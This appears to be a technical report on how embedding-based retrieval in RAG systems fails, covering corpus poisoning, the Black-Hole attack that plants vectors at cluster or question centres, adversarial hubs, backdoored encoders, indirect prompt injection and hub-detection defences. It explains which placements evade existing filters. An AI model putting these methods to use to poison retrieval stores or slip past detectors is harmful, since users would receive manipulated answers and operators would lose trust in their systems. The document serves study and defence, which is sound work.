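# Embedding distortion in retrieval-augmented language models: how irrelevant, harmful or manipulated text gets retrieved, and what it does to answers

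## How retrieval by embeddings works and where it can go wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents that were not part of its training. A search step fetches passages that look relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for using RAG. A model's knowledge stops when its training stops, so a question about a recent clinical trial needs text from outside. ChatGPT's web search and document upload both use RAG.

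The system usually searches by meaning. A model called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the system treats texts with nearby embeddings as related. The encoder and the search together make up the retriever, and the language model that writes the answer is the generator. This design assumes that a passage is relevant to a question if their embeddings are close. That is often true, but the system can also retrieve a passage whose embedding is close to the question's even though it doesn't answer the question.

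### One question through the pipeline

Suppose an employee asks a company assistant, "How many unused leave days can I carry into next year?" The company has already loaded its staff handbook into the system, and software has split it into pieces called chunks. Chunk length is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's file-search tool uses 800-token chunks by default, each overlapping the previous one by 400 tokens, so a 4,000-token document yields nine chunks and most sentences appear in two of them. Microsoft advises developers to start with 512-token chunks and some overlap. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, explain that documents are split because a single embedding of a long document on several themes reflects the dominant themes and obscures particular facts. But splitting can separate a chunk from the heading or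 sentence that gave it its meaning.

The encoder then computes an embedding for each chunk. It encodes documents separately from questions, so the system can do nearly all the work in advance, and only the question still needs encoding when the employee asks it. According to Shah and colleagues, this design creates a bottleneck, because the search cannot use any information that a chunk's single vector leaves out.

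A database called a vector store holds the embeddings. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a lookup in two steps. An index first finds the stored vectors nearest to the question's vector and returns their identifiers, and the system then fetches the records with those identifiers. Because the index compares only vectors, it ranks a record by its vector even if that vector does not match the record's text.

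Commercial systems add steps to this basic process. OpenAI's tool rewrites the user's question before searching, splits a complex question into several, and runs a keyword search alongside the embedding search. Developers can also set how much each search counts towards the final ranking, according to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide. The embedding search may therefore use the vector of a rewritten question that the employee never sees.

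The search passes on the k closest chunks, called the top-k. Often a second model, the reranker, then reorders them. It processes the question and each chunk together, so it picks up negations and exact matches that a single vector tends to lose. Because it needs a separate pass for every pair of question and chunk, it is far too slow for a whole collection and is run only on the top-k. It therefore can't recover the carry-over rule if the first search missed it.

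Finally the system assembles a prompt. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the last step as

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

where F is the generator, q the question, R(q, D) the evidence that the retriever picks from the document collection D, P the developer's instructions and y the answer. OpenAI's tool adds at most 20 chunks by default, up to 16,000 tokens of handbook, and its default minimum score is zero. A weak match can get through if nothing better turns up.

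### Cosine similarity and how training shapes it

"Close" needs a measure, and the common one is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, so only the angle between them affects the result. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026), which describes a Google model that embeds images, video and audio as well as text, uses the same measure to test retrieval. In *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), a retrieval model for Persian, every vector has length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the similarity equals the numerator.

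Two dimensions are enough to see what can go wrong. Let the employee's question have the vector (0.6, 0.8). Passage A, which states the carry-over rule, sits at (0.8, 0.6). Passage B, on how to book leave, sits at (0.96, 0.28). All three have length 1, so:

- question and A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- question and B: 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80

A ranks first, as it should. If the question's vector changes to (1, 0) and the handbook stays the same, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.96, so B now ranks first.

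How much this change in order matters depends on k, the number of chunks the system passes on. If it passes on one, the generator now gets the booking instructions but not the carry-over rule. If it passes on two, the generator gets both in the other order, which may do little harm. With 20, a change in order matters mainly if it pushes the useful passage out of the set or lets an unwanted one in. Real embeddings are longer than those in this example (OpenAI's tool uses 256 numbers for each), but the arithmetic is the same.

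Relevance enters the picture only through training. Developers collect questions paired with passages that answer them, and adjust the encoder until each question scores higher with its partner than with other passages, the "negatives". Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, give the usual objective, known as InfoNCE:

loss = −log( exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) )

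Here s⁺ is the question's score with the right passage, the sum runs over the right passage and all the negatives, and τ, the temperature, is a small number that magnifies differences between scores. *Yalda-Embedding* sets τ to 0.05. With this value, and with A as the right passage and B as the only negative, the fraction inside the logarithm is about 96 per cent for the question's first position and the loss is 0.04. For the shifted position, the fraction drops to 4 per cent and the loss rises to 3.2. Training lowers the loss by pushing the encoder towards the first arrangement.

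Training teaches the encoder only the contrasts that its training data contain. The easiest negatives to obtain are the other passages in the same training batch, and *Yalda-Embedding* relies on these alone. But if a question about leave is compared with passages on football and tax, the encoder can tell them apart by topic, and it gets little practice at distinguishing the rule on carrying leave over from the procedure for booking it. Developers therefore look for hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the question without answering it. Wischounig and colleagues report the gain on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark. Each question scores one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none reaches the top ten, and the scores are averaged. Batch negatives gave 0.261, hard negatives from a keyword search 0.299, and hard negatives that the encoder itself kept finding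 during training 0.330.

However, the passages most easily mistaken for answers are often answers that nobody labelled. *RocketQA* (2021) estimated that 70 per cent of the top-ranked unlabelled passages were relevant, and training an encoder on them as negatives pushes it away from correct results. The RocketQA retriever, trained with these passages filtered out, reached 0.370, though that compares two different systems and filtering may not account for the whole gain. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) still works around the problem by training first on batch negatives, with the mislabelled passages it could detect masked, and only then on mined hard negatives.

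### Four places where distortion enters

Closeness is an estimate of relevance that the encoder learned from its training pairs. Embedding distortion here means any case in which closeness doesn't match relevance to what the user asked. The literature has no single term for this. Li and colleagues write of "embedding space defects". *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "retrieval granularity mismatch" for attacks that work on whole documents but fail on chunks, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a category called "retrieval result manipulation". Each term covers only some of the cases. It helps to sort them by where the distortion enters, since each entry point requires different access.

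Retrieval can also fail without an attacker, because the encoder makes errors of its own. An ordinary question's embedding can land nearest to that of a distractor, a passage that resembles the question but does not answer it, because a single vector could not hold the detail that separates the two. Shah and colleagues describe how this gets worse unnoticed as language and facts change while the encoder stays the same. Any responsibility for these errors lies with the developer who chose the encoder and the chunk size.

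Changes to the question can also distort retrieval. Users can cause this themselves with typing errors and odd symbols, and Tran and colleagues cite benchmark work in which small edits like these changed retrieval enough to spoil the final answers. A step that rewrites the question before the search could do the same unnoticed. This is harder for an attacker, who has to get text into somebody else's question, for example through a ready-made prompt that people copy. Xu and colleagues list such attacks, including one that appends optimised tokens to a question so that the search returns false documents. The attacker does not need to change the document collection if the documents he wants are already in it.

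Passages are the part of the system most exposed to attack. Anyone who can publish text that the system later indexes can write a crafted passage, which is designed to be retrieved by chosen questions. Researchers call planting such passages corpus poisoning. It requires only what Tran and colleagues describe as insert-only access, which lets the attacker add documents but not read or delete existing ones. The attacker can use a public wiki page, for example. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) adds product reviews and support tickets, which enter a company's collection through channels the company opened. A single such document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

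Attackers differ in how much they know about the retriever. In a white-box setting, the attacker can inspect the encoder's parameters and compute which changes in wording would raise the score. In a black-box setting, the attacker sees only outputs, but papers differ on what counts as an output. Chang and colleagues call their attack black-box although it needs embeddings from the encoder's public interface. Tran and colleagues use the term only for attackers who see just the ranked documents, and call access to embeddings grey-box. This difference matters when comparing success rates. White-box access is often realistic because many encoders are free to download, and an attacker who cannot inspect the target may develop the attack on a similar open model.

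Most attack research concerns the stored content. Of the 64 attack papers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 42 first intervene there, five in the question, the ranking or the retriever, and one in how the generator uses what it receives. The other 16 try to extract private documents. These counts reflect what researchers study more than how often attacks occur. They also come from a selection of the literature, since the survey's experts cut 552 eligible papers to 132 and then added three.

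The last entry point is the stored vectors, or the file that contains the encoder. A planted vector doesn't have to be the real embedding of any text, so an attacker can place it wherever it will be retrieved for the most questions and attach any text to it. Such a vector can become a hub, an item that is among the nearest neighbours of far more questions than other items are. Li and colleagues grade attackers by what they can read. The strongest can export every vector in the store, a weaker one can export a fraction, and a third can export none but runs public questions through the same encoder and works from the results. All three also need write access to the stored vectors. Someone who can only post a review doesn't have it, because the system computes the review's vector from its text. In a fourth route, the attacker doesn't need this access, and instead uploads a public dataset with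 ready-made embeddings, some of them planted, and waits for a developer to download and index it.

To tamper with the encoder, an attacker needs access to its training data or to the way it is distributed. The attacker can then train in a backdoor, so that the encoder behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in a question, and then embeds that question close to the attacker's passages. One example in Xu and colleagues' survey uses such an encoder to introduce demographic bias into answers.

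### The user's words beside someone else's evidence

The user's words usually reach the generator intact, so it can mislead to say that distortion "shifts the intent of a prompt". In Tran and colleagues' formula, the question q appears twice, first as text for the generator and then as input to the retriever, and distortion acts on the second. The exception is when an attacker has added characters to the question itself, because the generator may receive those too. In the example, the generator still receives a question about carrying leave over, but the retrieved passage explains how to book leave. The generator's answer may point out that the passage does not help, draw on its training instead, or make up a carry-over rule from the booking instructions. Which of these happens depends on the generator, and better embeddings would not settle it.

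A language model also has its own embeddings, which are internal vectors for the tokens it processes. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embedding Poisoning* that whoever distributes a model file could alter these vectors. This risk is separate from problems in the search step.

Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which text gives the model orders. The injection is indirect when the orders arrive inside retrieved material. The US standards institute NIST (2025) explains that injection works because these models take in data and instructions through the same channel. A third party plants the orders, often harming the user.

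An instruction planted in a text has no effect until the search returns that text. Chang and colleagues base their analysis on this point and divide a malicious text into a part that gets it retrieved and a part that carries the instructions. On 11 standard search collections, malicious text without the first part never came up for natural questions. A crafted passage can also contain no instructions at all, only a false statement about leave days. NIST lists the poisoning of knowledge bases under indirect prompt injection, while Tran and colleagues treat the two as separate. Separating them is more useful, if only because a filter that looks for commands would let the false statement through.

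### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Theory explains why a failure should occur and under which conditions, but its conclusions are only guaranteed when those conditions hold. Chang and colleagues, for instance, prove that their search finds a wording nearly as effective as the best possible one if a text's score is the sum of contributions from each token position. Encoders that interpret words in context do not satisfy this condition exactly, so the proof makes the attack plausible, but experiments are needed to show whether it works on them.

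Controlled tests of retrievers measure which passages are retrieved and at what rank. They are well suited to studying retrieval and easy to repeat across many encoders and collections, but they don't measure how the retrieved passages affect the answer. A passage that ranks high in the first search may not even reach the prompt, because chunking and reranking can keep it out.

To study how passages affect the generator, researchers often choose the passages themselves instead of using a retriever, which this report calls a fixed-context test. If the answer changes when only the passage changes, the passage caused it. But the test doesn't measure how likely the passage is to be retrieved. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier injection studies on this ground: some put the malicious text in the "latest email" and had the user ask about the latest email, and others searched a collection with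 a single malicious text in it. The resulting success rates are conditional on retrieval, so quoting them as rates for a whole system overstates the risk.

Tests of whole pipelines cover both retrieval and generation, and come closest to measuring the risk a user faces. However, their results are specific to one combination of chunk size, k, reranker, generator and question set. Unless researchers record what happened at each stage, they can't tell whether an attack failed because the passage wasn't retrieved or because it was retrieved but didn't affect the answer, and these two cases call for different defences.

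Reports from deployed systems show that a failure happened outside the laboratory. They seldom give a failure rate, because operators rarely publish how many questions their systems answered well. Outsiders also often cannot tell whether the retriever or the generator was at fault.

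## What the geometry of embedding spaces predicts, and tests with planted vectors

The leave-days example used two dimensions, so it is a poor guide to embeddings with hundreds. As the number of dimensions grows, the distances between points become more similar, and the center of a group can be closer to most of its members than they are to each other. Ordinary passages almost never have embeddings at that center, but an attacker who can write vectors into the store can place one there.

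### Distances, cones and hubs

Li and colleagues prove their main theorem for passages whose embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve. Let m₁ be the total variance over all dimensions, and m₂ the sum of the squared variances along the distribution's main axes. The effective dimension

d_eff = m₁² / m₂

is roughly the number of dimensions that carry real variation. The squared distance between two random passages averages 2m₁, and its standard deviation is √(2/d_eff) times that average. With an effective dimension of 10 the ratio is 45 per cent, so some pairs are far closer than others. With 500 it is 6 per cent, and nearly every pair is about equally far apart. Mathematicians call this concentration of distances.

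The centre of the store, meaning the average of all its passages, is much closer. Its squared distance from a random passage is about m₁, half the usual squared distance between two passages. When distances vary by only a few per cent, hardly any two passages are that close by chance. A bigger store makes such a close pair more likely, but the effect is surprisingly small. If every dimension has the same variance, the theorem guarantees with 99 per cent probability that a given passage is closer to the centre than to any other passage once there are about 370 dimensions for a store of 1,000 vectors, or about 510 for a million.

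Real collections cover many subjects, so their embeddings form many clusters instead of one. Li and colleagues checked the prediction on passages from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one article. A single global centre was often the nearest neighbour in a small store, but less often as the store grew. They then split the store into clusters of about 100 passages and used each cluster's centre. Measured by cosine similarity, that centre was the nearest neighbour more than 74 per cent of the time at every store size up to 100,000 passages.

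Embeddings also tend to point in similar directions, so two unrelated passages can have a cosine well above 0. Researchers call this anisotropy and picture the embeddings as lying in a narrow cone. One identity links the cone's width to the centre. Scale the embeddings x₁ to xₙ to length 1 and let c be their average. Then

‖c‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · xⱼ

and the right-hand side is the mean cosine over all pairs. If the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, this mean would be close to 0 and the vectors would nearly cancel out. If the mean cosine is 0.5, the average has length 0.71. In such a store, a cosine of 0.5 is no sign that a passage is relevant, because a random passage scores just as high.

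Anisotropy can also mean that embeddings vary around their average mostly along a few directions. This kind gives passages near the centre less of an advantage in retrieval, because the embeddings behave like points in a low-dimensional space, where some passages are bound to be close together.

Points near the centre tend to become hubs. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) searched 5,000 photographs with 25,000 captions. If the results were spread evenly, each photograph would rank first for five captions, but the most frequent natural hub ranked first for 102. Hubs therefore cause some wrong results without an attacker, though this one ranked first for only 0.4 per cent of the captions.

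### Which sets of results a vector can reach

The number of dimensions also limits what a search can return, even with a perfectly trained encoder. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions d are needed if every possible set of k documents, out of n, is to be the top-k for some question. Their answer is

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

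where C(n, k) is the number of such sets and the margin γ is half the gap required between the lowest-scoring wanted document and the highest-scoring unwanted one. The proof is a packing argument. Two questions with different result sets must rank at least one pair of documents in opposite orders, which forces their vectors to lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question vectors therefore cannot overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives the bound.

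With a margin of 0.1 and a million documents, the lower bound is 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten and 425 for sets of 100. For the 20 chunks that OpenAI's file-search tool adds by default, the bound is 98, well below the 256 dimensions of that tool's embeddings. The bound therefore gives no reason to think 256 dimensions are too few, though it doesn't prove they are enough.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing upper bound. If every set of k documents must be retrievable, the margin can be at most about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions there are. For a collection of n documents, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient to get close to that limit. This number grows slowly with n, which helps explain why embeddings with about 1,000 dimensions work on collections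 of billions. The result also undercuts the larger figures from Weller and colleagues, because they assumed a margin of 0.1 and the largest possible margin for sets of 100 documents is about 0.05.

If the required margin can be almost zero, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents. For pairs (k = 2), each document gets its own number t and the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). The question's vector for retrieving documents a and b is the five coefficients of the polynomial (t − a)²(t − b)², with their signs reversed. Those two documents then score 0 and all the others score below 0. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the 2k + 1 result to argue that dimension alone cannot explain the failures that Weller and colleagues observed. But the scores in such a construction can be almost tied. For pairs from 46 documents, Bangachev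 and colleagues guarantee a margin of about 0.00000001, and rounding the vectors for storage could destroy it.

Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment without text, in which an optimiser moved the vectors freely. They added documents until it could no longer make every pair retrievable. With 100 documents it needed more than 18 dimensions, where the formula gives 4. By extrapolation, 1,024 dimensions would stop being enough at about 4 million documents. Five dimensions are enough in principle, so the experiment measured what the optimiser could find with the InfoNCE loss. Weller and colleagues go too far in treating the result as the best that any encoder could do. In tests by Bangachev and colleagues, training with the sigmoid loss instead succeeded with far fewer dimensions.

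The best-known evidence is LIMIT, a dataset that Weller and colleagues built to test real encoders. It holds 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct documents, drawn from a pool of 46. Leading encoders, whose vectors had 1,024 to 4,096 entries, struggled to get even 20 per cent of the correct documents into the top 100. BM25, a standard keyword method, scored almost perfectly. Given just the 46 documents, the best encoder still put fewer than 60 per cent of the correct ones in the top two. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 along with the questions, got every question right. But when the researchers replaced the liked items with synonyms in the 46-document version, BM25's score fell by 89 per cent and the Qwen3 encoder's by 39 per cent.

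Scores on LIMIT rose with the number of dimensions, and Weller and colleagues concluded that dimension is a fundamental limit. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) also interprets the theory as setting a limit that depends on dimension. But the free optimiser fitted the 46-document version into 12 dimensions, while encoders with thousands of dimensions still failed on it.

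Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested a different explanation by keeping an encoder's document vectors unchanged and searching directly for the best possible question vector. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, they found vectors that retrieved at least 95 per cent of the relevant documents. For new questions, the encoders' own question vectors rarely retrieved more than half of the relevant documents, and often less than a quarter. In the clearest case, Qwen3-Embedding-4B trained on LIMIT retrieved every correct document for the training questions but only 7 per cent for new ones, although it had seen all 46 documents during training.

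These figures depend partly on the training method, a light form of fine-tuning that ran for 3,000 steps, and a better method might narrow the gap. Wikum and colleagues also construct a task that a small network could perform, but that no learner could learn efficiently from aggregate statistics of the training data. The task is artificial, and a learner that examines individual examples solves it quickly. The measurements are stronger evidence, and they suggest that retrieval on these benchmarks usually fails because the encoder puts the question in the wrong place, even though a good place exists. When a question is far from its answer, other text can be closer to it.

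### The centre of a cluster

Suppose that a cluster of passages about leave has a mean pairwise cosine of r, and that an employee's question belongs to the same cluster. All the vectors have length 1. The question then has a cosine of about r with a typical passage. The average of the passages, c, has length √r by the identity above, and the question's dot product with it is r. Its cosine with the centre is therefore

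cos(q, c) = r / √r = √r

For r = 0.5, the question scores 0.50 with a typical passage and 0.71 with the centre. The centre scores higher because averaging cancels the details that set each passage apart and keeps what they share. This advantage, √r − r, peaks at 0.25 when r is 0.25 and shrinks to about 0.05 when r is 0.9. Li and colleagues measured average advantages of 0.23 and 0.24 for three encoders on HotpotQA, close to the maximum.

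A vector planted at the centre can outrank a typical passage without outranking the right one. If the passage with the carry-over rule scores 0.80, it stays first. If it scores 0.65, because the encoder placed the question badly or the handbook covers the rule only in passing, the planted vector comes first. The number of planted vectors also matters. If the right passage scores 0.80 and everything else scores below 0.71, ten vectors at the centre would take the other nine places in a top-10.

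The calculation also assumes the store compares angles. If the store uses plain dot products, a centre of length 0.71 scores only 0.50 and gains nothing, so the attacker has to stretch the vector to length 1 first.

### What happened when researchers planted vectors

In Li and colleagues' Black-Hole attack, the attacker groups the stored vectors into clusters, computes each cluster's centre, and inserts vectors with harmful text attached very close to the centre. The attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask. In the main tests, the planted vectors made up 1 per cent of the store, and the researchers ran up to 3,000 questions for each combination of dataset, encoder and search index.

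Li and colleagues report that when they placed all the planted vectors at one global centre, the vectors took about 30 per cent of the places in the top-10 lists, but they publish no breakdown of that figure. They give roughly 80 per cent for vectors placed at cluster centres, but their detailed results support this only for HotpotQA, where the share ranged from 65 to 81 per cent. It was 46 to 59 per cent on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and 30 to 58 per cent on MS MARCO. The paper's headline figure of 94.4 per cent is higher because it is the share of questions with at least one planted vector in the top ten, rather than the share of places.

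The attack's effect levelled off at about 1 per cent planted vectors. Most clusters held between 500 and 1,000 vectors, so this share amounts to five to ten per cluster, about enough to fill a top-10 list. At 0.1 per cent, planted vectors still filled 41 per cent of places on HotpotQA, but only 15 per cent on MS MARCO and 17 per cent on Natural Questions.

The results also fit the theory in two other ways. Planted vectors took fewer places when a question had close neighbours among the real passages. They took 11 to 26 per cent of the places on three older collections of vectors, which had only 96 to 128 dimensions and did not come from modern text encoders.

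An attacker who can't read the store can plant vectors at the centres of public questions instead. On 10 of 14 datasets these vectors took more than 30 per cent of places, and on several they did better than vectors based on the store. This makes sense if questions occupy a different region from passages, since few passages would then be as close to the questions as a vector planted among them. The method did poorly on the four datasets where questions and passages had similar embeddings.

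Li and colleagues also measured the effect on answers in a complete question-answering system, using F1, a score for word overlap with the reference answer. F1 fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. A reranker did not stop the attack, even when given more candidates. More than 80 per cent of questions still counted as successfully attacked, though a single planted item is enough for a question to count.

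Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment with pictures. They started from an ordinary photograph and made small changes to its pixels, each limited to about 6 per cent of the brightness range, until its embedding was close to the average embedding of 100 randomly chosen captions. When they added it to the 5,000 photographs, it was the top result for more than 21,000 of the 25,000 captions, around 200 times as many as the best natural hub. Their method also works on sound. A slightly altered recording of a barking dog came up in searches for classical concerts and soothing jazz.

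The two studies are not directly comparable. A single image dominated a gallery, while a single global centre for text took only about 30 per cent of places. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues aimed at the centre of the captions, which are the queries here. The captions also all described everyday photographs, while the text collections covered many unrelated subjects.

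### Who could plant vectors

One per cent of the store is about 90,000 vectors for MS MARCO's 9 million passages, and 1.4 million for a newer version with 138 million, on which the attack also worked. An insertion of that size might well attract attention, and anyone with the write access it requires may also be able to edit the real passages. The main advantage of planted vectors is that they come up for many different questions, without the attacker having to predict any of them.

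Reading the store is the easier part of the attack. When the attacker could read only a random tenth of the vectors, the planted ones still took 62 per cent of the retrieved places on HotpotQA, though only 26 per cent on Natural Questions and 19 per cent on MS MARCO. Later changes to the store can weaken the attack. When Li and colleagues added unrelated vectors equal in number to half the store, the planted share on HotpotQA fell to 33 per cent, though they call the effect of new data limited.

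Public datasets with ready-made embeddings offer a more plausible route, because the attacker controls the whole upload and planting 1 per cent of the vectors takes no extra effort. The attack took 71 to 76 per cent of places in three such datasets. It works only if a developer chooses the poisoned copy, uses the supplied vectors without recomputing them, and encodes users' questions with the matching encoder. None of the tests measured how often developers do this.

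Recomputing the vectors from the text removes the planted ones. Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to do often. They say 138 million passages would take more than ten hours on eight high-end processors, or between about $166 and $1,079 at OpenAI's prices. That doesn't seem prohibitive for a one-off check of a downloaded dataset, and checking a sample may be enough. If 1 per cent of the vectors don't match their texts, re-encoding 500 random records with the original encoder has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch. Filters at ingestion and signed vectors are also meant to guard against planted vectors.

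### Whether any text could produce such a vector

Such a check works only if the planted vector differs from the one its text would produce. Li and colleagues inserted their vectors directly and attached text afterwards, so their results don't show whether any text has an embedding at a cluster's centre. If such text exists, the threat is much wider, because someone could create a hub just by posting a review.

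They do show that the area around the centres is almost empty. This is weak evidence that no text could land there, because concentration predicts the same emptiness. In high dimensions, nearly all random points lie at a similar distance from the centre, and hardly any lie near it. The picture experiment is another reason for caution, because pixel changes too small to alter what a photograph shows turned one into a far larger hub than any ordinary photograph.

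Text is harder to adjust than images. An optimiser can change pixels by tiny amounts, following the gradient of the encoder's output, but it has to change text by whole words or word pieces. Zhang and colleagues note that existing attacks on text retrieval need documents that contain gibberish. But a crafted passage only has to score higher than the real passages for enough questions, which it can do without reaching the exact centre. Experiments that run actual text through an encoder can measure how often it outscores them.

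### Reducing and detecting hubs

If planted vectors work because they are hubs, an obvious defence is to transform the embeddings to reduce the number of hubs. Li and colleagues tried three existing methods. Z-score normalisation standardises the vectors' values. Centred normalisation subtracts the average vector and scales the results back to length 1. NoHub computes a new arrangement of the points with fewer hubs. They also tested a detector that removes suspicious vectors from the store. For the Contriever encoder with exact search, the table gives the percentage of top-10 places that planted vectors took and each method's recall, the share of correct results it still returned. In the detector test, the planted vectors were at the centres of the stored passages' clusters.

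| Defence | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | Recall in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 55 | 53 | not given |
| Z-score normalisation | 83 | 65 | 69 | 86–90 |
| Centred normalisation | 2 | 12 | 10 | 59–77 |
| noHub | 1 | 14 | 47 | 5–11 |
| Hub detector | 7 | 2 | 2 | 95–96 |

Z-score normalisation kept recall fairly high, but the planted vectors took more places than with no defence. noHub made the search nearly useless. Centred normalisation worked best of the three but lost between a quarter and two-fifths of the correct results. Few operators would accept that loss permanently to guard against an attack that may never happen.

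The detector needs much less computation. It draws a small sample of stored vectors from every cluster, searches with each of them, and counts how often every other vector comes up. It then removes any vector that comes up more than twice as often as the median, which is taken over only the vectors that come up at least once. With a fast approximate index, the search took about 1 to 17 seconds, and recall stayed at about 95 per cent.

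The detector failed, however, against vectors planted at the centres of public questions. Their share fell only from 93 to 92 per cent on HotpotQA and from 81 to 68 per cent on Natural Questions. The detector did better on MS MARCO, where their share fell from 39 to 17 per cent. It searches with stored passages, so it seldom finds these vectors, which lie near questions. Searching with users' past questions might help, but Li and colleagues report no test of this.

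Two filters designed for RAG systems had related problems. SeCon-RAG removes vectors too close to a cluster's centre. It caught 98 per cent of the vectors planted at passage centres, but only 13.5 per cent of those planted at question centres. TrustRAG splits each question's top 10 into two groups and rejects the denser one. It flagged 74 per cent of the vectors planted at passage centres and 58 per cent of those at question centres, but the planted vectors had already pushed most real passages out of the top 10, and only one to three clean documents remained.

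Attackers can also make hubs less conspicuous by targeting a single subject. Zhang and colleagues created hubs that came up only for searches related to a chosen concept, such as cars. The standard methods for reducing natural hubs were ineffective against these hubs, even though the attacker had not tried to evade them.

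## Retrieval errors without an attacker

An encoder can rank the wrong passage first even when nobody has planted vectors or tampered with anything else. Researchers look for the text features that mislead encoders by comparing passages that differ in only one respect.

### Short, early, repeated and literal

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built such passages from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia texts in which annotators have marked individual facts, such as a person's date of birth. The researchers turned the facts into questions ("When was Seyhun born?") and chose cases where a single sentence held the answer, so they could move that sentence or cut the text around it without losing the answer. They made 250 pairs for each feature.

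| Feature | Passage the retrievers preferred | Passage it competed with |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The answer sentence alone | The answer sentence followed by the rest of the text |
| Position | The answer sentence at the start | The answer sentence at the end |
| Repetition | The answer sentence and two others that name the subject | The answer sentence and two others that don't |
| Literal match | The name as the question has it ("Seyhun") | Another form of the name ("Houshang Seyhoun") |

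For every pair, the researchers subtracted the second passage's score from the first's. They then ran a paired t-test on the 250 differences:

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the average difference, s the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of pairs. A value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. In the literal-match test, six retrievers gave values of 13 to 17. Dividing these by √250 gives an average preference of 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the passage with the matching name scores higher in roughly 80 to 86 per cent of pairs.

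In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with 200 pairs per feature and found a significant preference in 21 of 24 combinations of retriever and feature. Length had the strongest effect, with an average t of 15.6, compared with 5.3 for position and 5.2 for repetition. Having a language model rewrite the question roughly halved the average t, but only by making the scores more variable, which raises s and lowers t even if the average preference stays the same.

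None of these preferences is an error in itself, because both passages in each pair contain the answer, and many readers would also choose the shorter one. They become a problem when the favoured passage doesn't answer the question. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore combined them in another 250 pairs. For the question of who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the two passages were:

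- **Without the answer:** the game's title twice, then "Assassin's Creed Unity received mixed reviews upon its release."
- **With the answer:** four sentences about Isa, a town in Nigeria, then one naming Ubisoft as the publisher, then the same four sentences about Isa.

The six main retrievers, including Contriever and Dragon+, each scored the passage with the answer higher in only one to six of the 250 pairs. ColBERTv2, which keeps a separate vector for every token, did so in 19 pairs, and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model from 2025, did so in 20.

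These pairs were built to make the retrievers fail, and few real documents about a Nigerian town mention a publisher partway through. The same retrievers do far better on Natural Questions, an ordinary benchmark with 2.7 million passages, where the best of them reached 75 per cent recall in the top ten. The combined test is better evidence of what raises an encoder's score than of how often searches fail.

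Fayyaz and colleagues also examined 60 retrieval failures by hand, some of which had more than one cause. They attributed 33 to long documents, 11 to literal matching, 6 to repetition and 2 to position. The sample is small, but it suggests that a preference can be very consistent in controlled pairs and still cause few of the errors in practice.

### How newer encoders handle position

Apart from ReasonIR-8B, the retrievers in both studies are old, and most date from 2021 to 2023. For recent encoders, the closest comparable evidence concerns position. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PosIR*, tested ten models on questions whose answers could lie anywhere in a document of up to about 2,000 tokens. They compared only documents of similar length, so that the difficulty of long documents would not look like an effect of position. Their score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when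 the right document appears nearer the top of the first ten results. They calculated it for 20 positions within the document and defined

position sensitivity = 1 − (lowest score / highest score)

A value of 0.2 means that the score at the worst position is 20 per cent below the score at the best.

| Encoder | Score, up to 512 tokens | Score, longest documents | Sensitivity, up to 512 tokens | Sensitivity, longest documents |
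|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73 | 54 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 76 | 52 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| KaLM-Embedding-12B | 74 | 28 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 70 | 16 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average of all ten | not given | not given | 0.18 | 0.41 |

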